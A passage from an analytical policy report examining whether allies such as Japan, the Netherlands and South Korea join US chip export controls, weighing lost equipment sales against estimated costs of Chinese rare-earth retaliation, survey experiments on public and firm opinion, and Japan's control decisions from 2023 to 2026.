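Some of these sales may exist only because Washington restricted American toolmakers first. Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026) tested this in *Throwing sand in the chips*, a study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They used monthly data from January 2017 to August 2024 on 32 categories of chips, wafers and equipment exported by the United States, the EU, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia. They examined four rounds of American controls between 2020 and 2023, leaving out the blacklisting of individual firms.

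They used a method called triple differences. Suppose Japan's exports to China of a tool that Washington restricts grow by 80 percent after the American rule, while its exports of unrestricted tools to China grow by 20 percent. Exports of the restricted tool have then risen 50 percent relative to the others (1.8 / 1.2 = 1.5). If exports of both kinds grew equally in Japan's other markets, they would attribute that 50 percent to the American rule. A general Chinese building boom would not explain the gap, because it would raise sales of both kinds of tool to China. A worldwide surge in demand for the restricted tool would not explain it either, because sales of that tool would also have grown faster in Japan's other markets.

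Bonnet and colleagues estimate that the American controls raised other suppliers' exports of restricted equipment to China by 66 percent on average, or about $11.5 billion a year. The increase was 139 percent for the EU, 94 percent for Singapore and 65 percent for Japan. Taiwan's equipment exports fell by 38 percent, which they attribute to its close ties with the American chip industry. American chip exports to China fell by 22 to 36 percent.

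It is less clear that the extra sales were backfill. American equipment exports did not fall by a statistically significant amount, so allied firms were not simply taking over lost American orders. China's total equipment imports also grew very fast, and in December 2023 they were nearly double their level a year earlier. Chinese factories knew that Dutch and Japanese controls were coming and had good reason to buy early, so some of the extra sales would probably otherwise have come in later years.

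The method also cannot rule out that China chose for its own reasons to buy more of exactly the tools Washington had restricted. When Bonnet and colleagues allowed for changes in Chinese demand for broader groups of products, the estimated increase fell from 66 to about 37 percent. That is still large, so the American controls very likely increased allied sales. But the 139 percent figure for the EU is best treated as an upper estimate.

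Even so, these extra sales make an ally more reluctant to match American rules. If the central estimates are right, 58 percent of the EU's later exports of this equipment to China, and 39 percent of Japan's, would not have happened without the American controls. An ally that then copied those controls would lose these sales as well as its older business, so the extra sales raise its L even without a threat from Beijing. The figures do not show what an ally would earn by adopting no controls, because the Netherlands and Japan both adopted narrower ones during the period.

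*Decoupling Risks* (Long 2025) simulates a similar shift for chips. It was published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that wants chip export controls kept to a minimum. Long assumes that American firms lose all their chip sales to China, which were worth $77 billion in 2024, and that Washington does not use the foreign direct product rule to stop other suppliers from taking those sales. He divides the lost sales among the remaining suppliers in proportion to their world market shares. In the model, South Korean firms gain $21 billion, EU firms $15 billion, Taiwanese firms $14 billion, Japanese firms $12 billion and Chinese firms $9 billion.

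The South Korean figure is probably too high. Long assumes that American firms supply about half of every type of chip that China buys, including memory, but gives their share of the world memory market as 25 percent. At that share, South Korea's gain in memory would be about $8 billion instead of $16 billion. Bonnet and colleagues also found that the actual controls have so far produced no significant overall increase in other countries' chip exports to China. This does not disprove Long's result for a total ban, because the controls covered only some chips and the foreign direct product rule applied. But it suggests that allies are more tempted to stay out of controls on equipment than controls on chips.

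### Two estimates for Japan

Most published estimates of the cost of Chinese retaliation concern rare earths. Takahide Kiuchi, an economist at the Nomura Research Institute, calculated that three months of Chinese restrictions would cost Japan ¥660 billion, or 0.11 percent of a year's GDP, according to Adnkronos' *Japanese Industries Worried over China's Export Controls*. The institute estimates that a full year would cost ¥2.6 trillion, or 0.43 percent. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) publicised both numbers in January 2026, just after Beijing restricted dual-use exports to Japan in a dispute over Taiwan.

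The one-year loss is almost exactly four times the three-month loss, so the calculation seems to assume that a shortage does the same damage every month. Factories would begin with some stock, so losses would start small and grow as it ran out.

*China's Export Restrictions on Rare Earths and Other Critical Minerals* (Akimoto, 2025), written for the brokerage Daiwa's research institute, gives a much higher estimate. If Japan received no Chinese rare earths and the resulting shortage of components lasted a year, its GDP would fall by 1.3 percent, or about ¥7 trillion, and 900,000 people would lose their jobs. If China also withheld other critical minerals, the losses would be 3.2 percent of GDP, or ¥18 trillion, and 2.16 million jobs.

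Akimoto used an input–output table, which records how much each industry buys from every other. The method involves separating rare earths from the broader category of chemicals or metals in which statisticians place them, then removing the Chinese supply and reducing the output of the industries that use it. Those industries then deliver less to their customers, whose output also falls, and so on through the table.

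The result depends mainly on what the economist assumes in the middle step. Suppose a car worth ¥3 million contains ¥3,000 of magnets, or 0.1 percent of its value. A conventional calculation assumes that losing the magnets does not affect the use of steel, glass or labour, so the carmaker loses only about 0.1 percent of its output. But a car with no motor cannot be sold, so Akimoto assumes that nothing can replace an essential input and the carmaker loses the whole ¥3 million. Akimoto counts an input as essential only if it exceeds a certain share of the value of production, so that losing a trace of some mineral does not shut down a whole industry in the calculation.

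The assumption is reasonable for a factory that has just run out of magnets but too pessimistic for a full year, when engineers could redesign some parts and carmakers could save scarce magnets for their most profitable models. Akimoto acknowledges that stockpiles and recycling might keep production going through a short interruption.

### Models that let firms adapt

An equilibrium model adds prices to the input–output table. When magnets become scarce, their price rises until the firms that need them least stop buying. Some firms switch to other materials, and workers move from shrinking industries to growing ones. The economist solves for the prices and wages at which supply and demand match again, then compares GDP with its level before the shortage.

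In *Macroeconomic Effects of Rare Earths Supply Chain Disruptions*, Bogmans, Jerez-Osses and colleagues (2026) built a model of this kind at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and used it to simulate an 80 percent cut in each country's supply of rare earths and magnets. If firms can hardly substitute at all, which they consider realistic for less than a year, GDP falls by 1.8 percent in Japan, 1.5 percent in the United States and 1.2 percent in Germany. If firms can substitute fairly easily, as they might after five years, the average loss is 0.006 percent. Almost all of the difference comes from the elasticity of substitution between rare earths and other inputs, which is 0.015 in the first case and 0.8 in the second.

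Aguilar, Darracq Pariès and colleagues, in *Global implications of export controls on rare earths*, a European Central Bank paper, use a simpler formula that shows why this number matters so much. Let α be the share of spending that goes on rare earths, r the fraction of the normal supply still available, and σ the elasticity of substitution. If the supply of everything else stays the same, output as a fraction of its normal level is

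[α r^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − α)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Aguilar and colleagues set α at 0.0003 for the United States, meaning that rare earths account for three cents of every $100 spent on inputs. The table shows the output loss the formula gives for this value.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Loss if supply falls by 25% | Loss if supply falls by 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| 0.2 | 0.02% | 0.1% |
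| 0.1 | 0.04% | 1.6% |
| 0.05 | 0.4% | 23% |

At an elasticity of 0.1, the paper's main assumption, doubling the cut from 25 to 50 percent makes the loss about forty times larger. With the 50 percent cut, halving the elasticity to 0.05 makes the loss about fifteen times larger still. Economists cannot measure the elasticity with anywhere near the precision needed to choose between these outcomes. Aguilar and colleagues take their value from a study of how demand for minerals responds to price, which they admit is a different concept.

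The 23 percent figure is not believable for a whole country. The formula assumes that every product needs rare earths, but industries that rely on them produce only 4 to 7 percent of American output. Aguilar and colleagues therefore also use two larger models. Across all three, they estimate that a partial Chinese restriction lasting 18 months would reduce American output by 0.3 to 0.6 percent. A nearly complete ban with very little substitution would reduce it by about 2 percent.

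The two papers disagree about Japan. Bogmans and colleagues find it the most exposed of the six countries they study, but in Aguilar and colleagues' simplest model it is less vulnerable than the United States. They differ because Bogmans and colleagues cut every country's supply by the same 80 percent, which ignores Japan's success in finding other suppliers. Adnkronos reports that China's share of Japan's rare-earth imports fell from 90 percent in 2010 to about 60 percent in 2024. But CGTN puts Japan's dependence on China close to 100 percent for dysprosium and terbium. If Beijing withheld only those two, Bogmans and colleagues' ranking might be more accurate.

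The estimates for Germany have a different weakness. Bogmans and colleagues had detailed data on rare-earth use only for American industries, so they assumed that rare earths make up the same share of purchased inputs for a German carmaker as for an American one. The German loss also depends on how they measure GDP. It is 1.2 percent when they value output at the foreign price of imports but 2.1 percent in real terms, which makes Germany more exposed than the United States. They name South Korea as another exposed economy but do not model it.

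Some published figures are much larger. The International Energy Agency warned that full Chinese controls would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk, according to Global Trade Review's *Rare earths need financing overhaul as China threat looms*. This is the value of everything made with rare earths, not an estimate of what would be lost. Bogmans and colleagues use a similar method, counting the full price of a $100,000 truck as exposed if it contains one rare-earth catalyst. Using such a figure as R would greatly exaggerate the danger.

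Losses from other minerals may be far smaller. In 2024 the US Geological Survey estimated that a total Chinese ban on gallium and germanium would lower American GDP by $3.4 billion, or about 0.01 percent. The restrictions that followed may have cost even less. Aguilar and colleagues report that Chinese controls did not materially affect American consumption of either metal in 2023 and 2024, partly because traders rerouted supplies through third countries.

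### Both costs for one country

The two costs are easiest to compare for Japan. If a new control blocked ¥500 billion a year of equipment sales, about half of what Tokyo Electron sells in China, and all of it were lost income, the loss would equal 0.08 percent of Japan's GDP. The true loss would be smaller, because some of the money would have paid for imported parts and some of the machines could be sold elsewhere.

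Retaliation would cost more than the lost sales, but it might not happen. The table shows how likely a cut-off would have to be for its expected cost to equal one year of lost sales (¥500 billion) or five (¥2.5 trillion). It includes the five-year figure because a control may last much longer than a cut-off.

| Chinese cut-off | Cost to Japan | Break-even chance, one year of lost sales | Break-even chance, five years of lost sales |
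|---|---|---|---|
| Rare earths, three months (Nomura) | ¥0.66 trillion | 76% | None |
| Rare earths, one year (Nomura) | ¥2.6 trillion | 19% | 96% |
| Rare earths, one year (Akimoto) | ¥7 trillion | 7% | 36% |
| Rare earths and other critical minerals, one year (Akimoto) | ¥18 trillion | 3% | 14% |

If Japanese officials expected a three-month interruption, lost sales would be the greater concern in almost any circumstances. Over five years, even a three-month cut-off that was certain to happen would cost less than the control itself. If they expected China to withhold all critical minerals for a year, a 14 percent chance of that happening would be enough to make retaliation the larger cost. Two well-informed officials could therefore disagree about whether retaliation should affect the decision, just because they expected cut-offs of different lengths.

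A cut-off would do the most damage after firms' stocks run out and before alternative supplies become available. Aguilar and colleagues cite reports that Western firms hold enough stock for two to six months, and they expect new mines, refineries and recycling plants to reduce dependence after two to five years. They therefore chose 18 months for their scenario. Lost equipment sales could continue for as long as the export control did, although Chinese toolmakers might eventually have taken many of those orders anyway.

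Tokyo Electron, its suppliers and its shareholders would bear most of the lost sales. But in Akimoto's wider scenario, makers of cars and other transport equipment are hurt most, with output falling by 17.6 percent, while shops and service firms suffer much less. This helps to explain Toyota's warning to the Japanese government in 2024.

In Europe, the companies that lose sales and those hurt by retaliation may be in different countries. A Dutch export control would reduce ASML's sales, but if China responded by withholding magnets from the EU, German carmakers would be among the main victims. In Bogmans and colleagues' model, German car output falls by 5.8 percent. A Dutch government that considered only Dutch losses would underestimate R for the EU as a whole.

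China might also retaliate through tourism. Kiuchi estimated that a fall in Chinese tourism could cost Japan ¥1.79 trillion over a year, or 0.29 percent of GDP, according to MSNBC's *Diplomatic spat between Tokyo and Beijing threatens Japan's already fragile economy* (2025). Adding this to Nomura's one-year estimate for rare earths gives a total of about ¥4.4 trillion, some of which hotels and restaurants would bear. Daiwa Institute of Research (2026) reported that the number of Chinese visitors had halved by March 2026, while rare-earth imports from China were still stable in January.

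Dai-ichi Life Research Institute found that Japan's imports of Chinese yttrium oxide fell sharply in 2026. Toolmakers use this compound to protect the chambers of etching machines. If China withheld it in response to export controls on chipmaking equipment, firms such as Tokyo Electron could lose Chinese customers and struggle to build machines for other customers.

The comparison also depends on how much a cut-off would hurt China, since that affects p. Akimoto thought weak demand at home might make Beijing hesitate. But in Aguilar and colleagues' largest model, Chinese output rises slightly at first, because Chinese firms can charge more for scarce materials. They expect the main harm to China to come later, as customers find substitutes and China loses leverage. If so, Beijing has more reason to avoid a long cut-off than a short one, and the most expensive scenarios for Japan are the least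 likely.

None of these studies estimates the monetary value of S, the security an ally gains from the control. Aguilar and colleagues estimate that tighter American chip controls would have a macroeconomic effect of less than 0.1 percent, but that is a poor measure of success because the controls are not meant to shrink China's economy. If Japanese officials put the chance of Akimoto's ¥7 trillion loss at 20 percent, the expected cost of retaliation would be ¥1.4 trillion. With another ¥500 billion in lost sales, and no compensation or American penalties, the control would have to provide more than ¥1.9 trillion worth of security in its first year to be worth joining, and no published estimate shows whether it would.

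## Surveys and experiments on voters and firms

Economists can estimate how much output Japan would lose without Chinese rare earths, but ministers also have to judge whether voters and companies would put up with the loss. Voters may punish a government for joining a chip control if they fear Chinese retaliation, or for backing down if they resent the threat.

### Fear and defiance

Under the fear hypothesis, a threat makes people expect higher prices or lost jobs, so they turn against the policy and press their government to drop it. Under the defiance hypothesis, the threat makes them angry, or convinces them that a policy Beijing dislikes must be worth having, so support rises. The fear effect should be strongest among people whose income depends on China, and the defiance effect among people who already see China as a threat.

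Davies, Edney and Williams (2025), in *Public Opinion and China's Strategic Communication*, tested both ideas in Britain. In November 2021 they surveyed 3,125 people about China General Nuclear, a Chinese company involved in building the Hinkley Point nuclear power station. Some respondents read that, according to the Chinese government, removing the company would reduce future Chinese investment in Britain. This message backfired among people who saw China as a threat to national security. Compared with a control group that read no Chinese message, support for keeping the company was 23 percent lower among those who saw a very large threat and 9 percent lower among those who saw a fairly large one. The message had no clear effect on everyone else. Respondents who thought China important to the British economy reacted no differently from the rest.

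These results suggest that Chinese threats provoke defiance, but respondents may have been reacting more to China as the source than to the threat itself. Other respondents read milder Chinese arguments, such as a warning that Britain would miss its carbon targets without the company. Among those most worried about China, these arguments reduced support by 19 to 25 percent, about as much as the threat did. If any message from Beijing provokes resistance, China may do better to slow a few export licences without commenting publicly.

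People may also express defiance of China in a survey without changing what they buy. Davies and colleagues cite a study of the THAAD dispute by Sung and Park (2022), which found that Chinese sanctions increased South Korean support for the missile-defence system and hostility towards China, but that consumers did not change how they bought Chinese goods.

For *Public responses to foreign protectionism* (2022), Steinberg and Tan told some Chinese respondents in April 2019 that the United States had raised its trade barriers that year. Of these respondents, 26 percent wanted China to raise its own barriers, compared with 13 percent of the control group. When Steinberg and Tan repeated the experiment in 2021, the shares were 70 and 52 percent. Most of the effect came from a loss of enthusiasm for trade in general, which they call generalized reciprocity, and only a small part came from a wish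 to retaliate against the United States. By the same logic, Chinese restrictions could make voters in allied countries more willing to limit trade with China, and American tariffs could make them less willing to cooperate with Washington.

Defiance may also weaken as economic losses grow. In another experiment on the same trade war, Chinese respondents were less willing to stand firm when they expected such losses, and the losses mattered more to them as the dispute went on.

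### The South Korean experiment on the Quad

A 2022 experiment in South Korea tested more directly whether fear of China makes an ally's voters reluctant to side with Washington. It concerned the Quad, a security group of the United States, Japan, Australia and India. Between April and July, 2,110 South Koreans completed an online survey with quotas for age, gender and region. The researchers dropped anyone who finished in under three minutes, leaving 1,890 people.

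All of them read that many people see the Quad as a way to counter China, that China was South Korea's largest trading partner and had criticised the group, and that South Korea had been invited to join. The researchers then randomly divided them into four groups. The control group read nothing more. The second group read that the United States had said membership would strengthen its alliance with South Korea. The third read that China had warned it would "retaliate with strong economic sanctions" if South Korea joined, and the fourth read both statements.

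In the control group, 48.5 percent agreed that South Korea should join and 33 percent neither agreed nor disagreed. The sanctions warning lowered support and the alliance message raised it, but neither effect was statistically significant. With 465 people in the control group and 498 in the sanctions group, the difference between them has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, so the measured fall must have been smaller than that. An experiment of this size would fail to detect a true fall of 5 points about two times in three. The result makes a collapse in support very unlikely, but it does not rule out a drop large enough to worry a government.

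The researchers also looked at the people who should be most receptive to fear, those who did not feel threatened by China and depended on it economically, for example through their jobs. Their support was 31.4 percent in the control group and 23.9 percent among those who read both statements. But this comparison involved only 52 people, so two or three different answers could have produced the gap. Among people who felt threatened by China and did not depend on it, support was 51.2 percent in the control group and 53.3 percent after both statements, which was also not a significant difference.

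Existing views of China mattered far more than the messages did. People who felt very threatened by China were 46.8 percentage points more likely to support joining than people who felt very unthreatened. Supporters of the conservative People's Power Party were 15.9 points more likely to do so than independents. Economic dependence on China made no significant difference, which is some evidence against the fear hypothesis, at least for ordinary voters.

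### Why a reminder may change nothing

The sanctions warning may have had little effect because respondents had already taken retaliation into account. About 78 percent had at least heard of the debate over the Quad, and many remembered the THAAD dispute. Suppose learning of possible sanctions lowers people's support by 10 points. If 78 percent of respondents already knew, the warning would lower average support by only about 2 points, even though the prospect of sanctions had lowered it by 10 points in total.

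The respondents' explanations support this interpretation. Among the 755 people who explained their answers, opponents of joining often worried about upsetting China, and supporters tended to describe it as a security threat. Respondents used the word "China" 292 times and mentioned the United States only 50 times. Even people who had read only the American message wrote mostly about China.

Fear and defiance may also have cancelled each other out. Some respondents wrote that China was bullying South Korea again, and supported joining for that reason. Others resented the American message, and one wrote that South Korea "is not a US vassal state". This objection is about sovereignty, so it would remain even if China promised not to retaliate.

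Steinberg and Tan's surveys suggest that a reminder can greatly understate the effect of a real event. In each of their two 2019 surveys, reminding people of American tariffs lowered average support for open trade by about 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 10. Between the first survey in April and the second in July and August, the United States sharply raised tariffs and blacklisted Huawei, and support in the control group fell by about 2 points. Different people answered the two surveys, so the comparison is not exact, although differences in age, education and similar characteristics did not explain the fall. Real Chinese sanctions could likewise change South Korean opinion much more than one sentence about them did.

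### Opinion under real pressure

Japan is a recent case of opinion under real Chinese pressure. On 7 November 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told parliament that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, which would allow Japan to use force to support an ally. Przystup, writing for the Hudson Institute, reports that China reimposed its ban on Japanese seafood, warned its citizens about travelling to Japan and threatened further steps unless Takaichi retracted the remarks.

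Japanese voters did not turn against Prime Minister Takaichi over her remarks on Taiwan. Jiji Press' *40 Pct in Japan Support Takaichi's Remarks on Taiwan* reports that 39.5 percent of respondents in a December poll called the remarks appropriate, 25.4 percent disagreed and 35.1 percent were undecided. A Kyodo News poll later that month is a better test of fear because it also asked about economic harm. ANI's *Japan PM Takaichi's Cabinet Approval Rating Falls to 67.5 Per Cent* reports that a majority thought the remarks could hurt Japan's economy, yet 57 percent did not consider them careless. At least some respondents must therefore have thought the remarks could do economic harm without considering them careless.

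Takaichi's general popularity is weaker evidence of defiance. Five polls that month put her government's approval at 67 to 75 percent, according to The Straits Times' *Japanese PM's support stays solid as China spat festers* (2025). But ANU Crawford School's *Takaichi enjoys popularity amid Japan's rightward turn* also credits her conservative politics and a spending package that cut energy bills. The polls were taken after China stopped buying Japanese fish but before January 2026, when Beijing restricted dual-use exports to Japan and threatened the supply of minerals that Japanese factories need.

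*Stand up like a Taiwanese* (University of Cambridge) found that as Chinese coercion grew, more Taiwanese saw China as a threat and wanted to resist it. It used surveys from 2016, 2019 and 2020 that compared support for working with the United States and Japan against China with support for other options, including siding with China. Researchers cannot randomly assign Chinese coercion, so other events in those years, such as Beijing's crackdown in Hong Kong, could explain part of the change. The Heritage Foundation (2025), a conservative American think tank, similarly says that in Australia a Chinese list of grievances angered the public and strengthened politicians who favoured a harder line.

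### What Taiwanese voters would pay for chip controls

Singer (2024), in *Public Opinion and National Security*, asked Taiwanese voters directly about chip export controls. In May and June 2024, 2,501 people read that Taiwan makes 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips and that this lead may help protect it. Some also read that China could overtake Taiwan by 2029 or 2034, and others read the same about the United States. Singer then asked whether they would support restricting chip exports if doing so raised the cost of living by 10 percent.

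About half of the control group said yes, compared with 59 percent of those who had read about China. Reading the American version made no significant difference. In terms of the participation condition, a stronger Chinese rival raised the value people placed on S, the security gained from a control. Singer described the cost as a general rise in prices and did not mention Chinese retaliation, so the experiment cannot show how voters would react to a threat from Beijing.

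Party loyalty made a larger difference. Supporters of the governing Democratic Progressive Party, which emphasises Taiwan's separateness from China, were about 27 points more likely to accept the price rise than supporters of the opposition Kuomintang. When Singer analysed each party separately, the news about China had a significant effect only on governing-party supporters. A change of government could therefore weaken support for a control even if Beijing did nothing.

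The answers probably exaggerate what people would pay in practice. Singer acknowledges that respondents may have trouble picturing a 10 percent rise in the cost of living. They can also agree to one in a survey without having to pay it. Taiwan is also an unusual case. APARC's *Survey Reveals How Taiwanese Citizens View National Security* finds that people there closely associate debates about TSMC's investments with national defence. Dutch voters are unlikely to feel that their survival depends on ASML.

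### Japanese manufacturers

Companies have more immediate reasons than voters to care about a supply cut. *How Geopolitics Shapes Policy Preferences of Firms* (Naoi, Ito and Jinji, 2026) reports a survey of Japanese manufacturers conducted for the Research Institute of Economy, Trade and Industry (RIETI), a policy institute in Tokyo. Of the 15,000 medium-sized and large firms contacted, 1,855 replied between 4 April and 17 June 2025, while Japan was negotiating over American tariffs and China was restricting exports of rare-earth magnets.

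Each firm considered three short scenarios in which something disrupted the supply of critical goods. The cause was the United States, China or a natural disaster for half the firms, and "an ally", "a non-ally" or a natural disaster for the other half. Naoi and colleagues also varied who suffered: the firm itself, Japan's chip industry, manufacturers in general or ordinary citizens. They asked what the government should do. Across all the scenarios, 47.5 percent chose diplomacy and aid, 46.5 percent chose subsidies for domestic production and new suppliers, and 6 percent chose tighter restrictions on trade and investment.

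In a simple comparison, firms' choices did not differ significantly between disruptions caused by China or the United States and those caused by a natural disaster. If firms were especially afraid of China, they might have chosen diplomacy more often when China was the cause. They were 6 percentage points more likely to choose diplomacy when the cause was an unnamed ally. In a fuller statistical model, an unnamed non-ally also increased support for diplomacy. In the same model, firms were more likely to prefer trade restrictions to subsidies when the cause was China or a non-ally, which looks more like defiance than fear.

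Naoi and colleagues also asked how the government and private firms should share the cost of finding new suppliers. Firms wanted the government to pay more when an ally had caused the disruption, but the average answer moved by only about 0.1 on a five-point scale. Among firms that imported or exported, the shift was about 0.23, and a disruption caused by a non-ally had a similar but smaller effect. Nearly half of all firms would not accept any special tax to fund the subsidies. An ally's firms may therefore support protection against retaliation only if the government provides most of C, the compensation in the participation condition.

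The surveyed firms also found American policy at least as unpredictable as Chinese policy, rating their uncertainty at 7.09 and 6.90, respectively, on a scale from 0 to 10. They did so even though 65.5 percent saw China as more of a threat than a partner and only 21 percent said the same of the United States.

The experiment does not show whether these firms would oppose a chip control. Respondents judged what Japan should do after a disruption, when a control might already be in force. "Diplomacy" could mean persuading Beijing to resume shipments or giving up the policy that provoked Beijing. Only 12.4 percent of the firms contacted replied, and the employees who answered gave their own views instead of an official company position.

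### From opinions to government decisions

Politicians respond to polls on some security questions. Davies and colleagues cite an experiment in which polling data influenced British members of parliament considering whether to send naval forces to the South China Sea. But joining the Quad or sending a warship is visible and easy for voters to understand. If a government banned engineers from repairing certain chipmaking machines in China, the affected companies would notice at once, but few voters would.

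Even an accurate survey of all voters or firms could miss the pressure on a government. Most Japanese manufacturers might support a control, for example, while one large carmaker privately warns officials about its mineral supplies, as Toyota did in 2024. Security officials may also disagree with business. Miller wrote in a 2023 commentary posted by Tufts University that companies disliked the new chip controls but the security agencies in each key country supported them.

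None of these experiments tests whether people would support a chip control if China threatened to retaliate against their country. Researchers could test this by asking Dutch voters about a plan to stop ASML from servicing its machines in China. A random half would read that China had promised not to retaliate, and the other half would read that it would withhold magnets from European factories. The promise is important because it could remove a fear that respondents may already have, whereas the South Korean experiment could only remind its respondents of that fear.

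The same survey could test the other reasons for allied reluctance by independently varying three more details: whether ASML would lose a little or a lot of revenue, whether the Dutch government or Washington had proposed the ban, and whether the United States had committed to keeping its own controls. About 3,140 people would be enough to detect a 5-point effect of each detail four times out of five. Adding a third version of the threat, in which magnet deliveries slow without explanation, would raise the required sample to about 4,700 but show whether quiet pressure avoids the defiance seen in Britain.

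A parallel survey could ask European companies what they would tell their governments about the same plan, and record their sales in China and their stocks of magnets. Some carmakers may sell little in China but have few magnets in stock. If they opposed the servicing ban only when they read about retaliation, lost sales in China could not explain their opposition.

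## Decisions in Japan and South Korea

Ministers in Japan and South Korea have had to respond to real Chinese threats, rather than the hypothetical ones put to survey respondents. Both countries are American allies with large chip industries that depend on Chinese minerals. Japan has adopted its own controls on chipmaking equipment, while South Korea has mostly left restrictions to the United States.

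### Japan's 2023 equipment controls

On 14 February 2023, two weeks after news broke of Japan's tentative deal with the United States and the Netherlands, a journalist asked Japan's industry minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, whether joining them would damage the economy. China was the largest foreign market for Japanese chipmaking equipment, with 33 percent of sales in fiscal 2021. The journalist also blamed an earlier semiconductor agreement with the United States for crushing Japan's chip industry. Nishimura replied that the government had decided nothing yet and that companies had reported no significant direct impact from the American rules. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which runs Japan's export controls, published the transcript as *Press Conference by Minister Nishimura (Excerpt)* (2023). The exchange covered lost sales and American pressure but not Chinese retaliation.

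Nishimura announced the controls on 31 March. Exporters of 23 types of equipment would need the ministry's approval to ship to about 160 destinations, including China, while exports to 42 trusted territories would face lighter procedures, according to CNN (2023). Nishimura said the aim was to prevent military use, and the ministry said it was not targeting any particular country. China's foreign ministry said that countries that weaponise trade harm themselves as well as others, but it made no specific threat.

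The controls imposed fairly low economic costs on Japan. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies expected little additional effect on Tokyo Electron as long as Japan went no further than the United States. Japan also kept more discretion than the United States to approve sales. CSIS cites a Reuters report that Japanese officials would not start from a presumption of denial, unlike American officials, who generally do for controlled chips bound for China.

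China announced its licence requirements for gallium and germanium exports on 3 July, about three weeks before the Japanese controls took effect, and Japan kept to its timetable. On 1 August, in another *Press Conference by Minister Nishimura (Excerpt)* (METI, 2023), Nishimura said he expected no immediate impact from the licences and would respond under World Trade Organization (WTO) rules if China applied them unjustly. He did not connect the licences to Japan's controls.

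### The 2024 warning and Toyota

By mid-2024 American officials wanted Japan to tighten its export controls further. Alan Estevez, the US under secretary of commerce responsible for export controls, met METI officials in Tokyo on 20 June. METI's *Press Conference by Minister Saito (Excerpt)* (2024) confirms the meeting, but the minister refused to discuss what Estevez had asked for.

The clearest known Chinese threat against an ally over chip controls became public that September. Leonard and colleagues reported in Bloomberg that senior Chinese officials had repeatedly told their Japanese counterparts to expect severe economic retaliation if Tokyo further restricted the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment. Toyota had privately warned about its mineral supplies, and its investment in TSMC's new chip campus in Kumamoto gave it more influence over chip policy than most carmakers had.

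Bloomberg attributed all of this to unnamed people. Toyota said only that it constantly reviewed its procurement, METI had no immediate comment, and the Chinese foreign ministry objected to a "technology blockade" without mentioning minerals. According to the electronics news site Evertiq, the Financial Times also reported that month that Japan feared losing gallium and graphite supplies and was talking with Washington about limiting the damage. The two outlets may have relied on some of the same people. Japanese negotiators also had a motive to publicise the threat, since it strengthened their case for American help.

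Still, American officials worked with Japan on a plan for mineral supplies, which suggests that at least one of the two governments took the threat seriously. The plan was an offer of compensation, the term C in the participation condition. The Biden administration remained confident of a deal by the end of the year. A senior American official told Bloomberg that support for tighter controls extended across the Japanese government and would survive Prime Minister Kishida's resignation.

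### What Japan adopted, delayed and left out

Japan has kept adding controls after Chinese pressure. The later dates in the table come partly from Timewell, a Japanese vendor of export-compliance tools.

| Chinese pressure on Japan or on all buyers | Next Japanese control to take effect |
|---|---|
| 3 July 2023: announcement of gallium and germanium licences | July 2023: 23 types of chipmaking equipment |
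| Reported 2 September 2024: private warnings of severe retaliation | 8 September 2024: four chip and quantum computing items |
| 3 April 2025: report that China would take "necessary measures" | Late May 2025: more than a dozen chip-related items |
| 6 January 2026: ban on dual-use exports for Japan's military | 14 February 2026: equipment containing reprogrammable chips |

Japan had approved at least three of these controls before China applied pressure. For example, the government issued the order for the May 2025 controls on 28 March, six days before the Chinese warning. The dates are good evidence that Beijing did not make Tokyo reverse its decisions, but they do not show whether officials had dropped other proposals earlier.

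Japan's September 2024 controls covered technology for gate-all-around transistors, which the most advanced chips use. They attracted almost no press coverage, although very similar American rules had made headlines days earlier, and China did not react noticeably in public. Domino Theory, an analysis site, suggests that Japan was tightening its rules as quietly as possible to avoid provoking Beijing. It also quotes a Japanese official who objected to the American practice of naming China: "all you need to do is control the item." By avoiding publicity, Japan may have restricted the same goods with a lower chance of retaliation.

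American lawmakers wanted Japan to tighten its controls further. In an October letter to Japan's ambassador, the leaders of the House committee on China warned that Washington could impose its own curbs on Japanese companies or deny American subsidies to toolmakers that sold to China. They also rejected claims that the controls had materially hurt Tokyo Electron, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Japan Pressed by US Lawmakers to Strengthen Chip Curbs on China* (2024). In late November, Fortune (2024) still described Japan and the Netherlands as resisting recent American pressure.

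The Asia Group expected Japan to follow the American carve-out of 2 December with its own controls within days or weeks, but Japan did not publish a proposal until late January. A translation in CSIS's *January 2025 Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2025) shows that the proposal covered testing and measuring equipment, design software, materials and chips. The controls took effect in late May.

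Japan took about four months to go from announcement to enforcement in both 2023 and 2025, so it was not unusually slow by its own standards. The gap between the American rule and the Japanese one shrank from more than nine months to less than six. A deal may have been delayed in autumn 2024, when the Biden administration had hoped to finish one before the American election. But Japan also got a new prime minister that October, who then lost his majority in an early election, and those events could explain a few months' delay without any Chinese threat.

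WorldECR's *China warns it will counter Japanese export controls* (2025) reports the Chinese commerce ministry's response to Japan's new list, a response state media published on 3 April. The next day China announced licensing requirements for rare-earth exports to all countries, but President Trump's tariffs of 2 April are a more likely explanation for these than Japan's controls. No Chinese measure that spring is known to have singled out Japan over the controls.

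The evidence that Japan limited what it would control is stronger than the evidence that it delayed. *Trump team seeks to toughen Biden's chip controls over China* (Hawkins, Koc and Leonard, 2025) reports that in February 2025 the Trump administration was still asking Tokyo to stop Tokyo Electron's engineers from maintaining equipment in China. Chinese officials had specifically warned Japan about servicing, so fear of retaliation may have contributed. Japan also faced a legal obstacle, because it would need to amend its foreign exchange law to restrict Japanese engineers who live abroad, according to CSIS's *Key Differences Remain between U.S. and Japanese Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*. But the law already let METI control goods, so METI could have restricted some spare parts without an amendment. Either restriction would have cost Tokyo Electron servicing revenue.

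Japan also helped to narrow an American control. Unnamed officials told Hawkins and colleagues that Biden officials considered blocking the Chinese memory maker ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) from buying American technology but gave up because Japan objected. Silicon UK's *US Exempted China DRAM Makers From Controls ‘Under Pressure From Japan’* offers a commercial explanation for the objection: Tokyo Electron was a major supplier to CXMT and earned 45 percent of its revenue in China in the half-year to September 2024.

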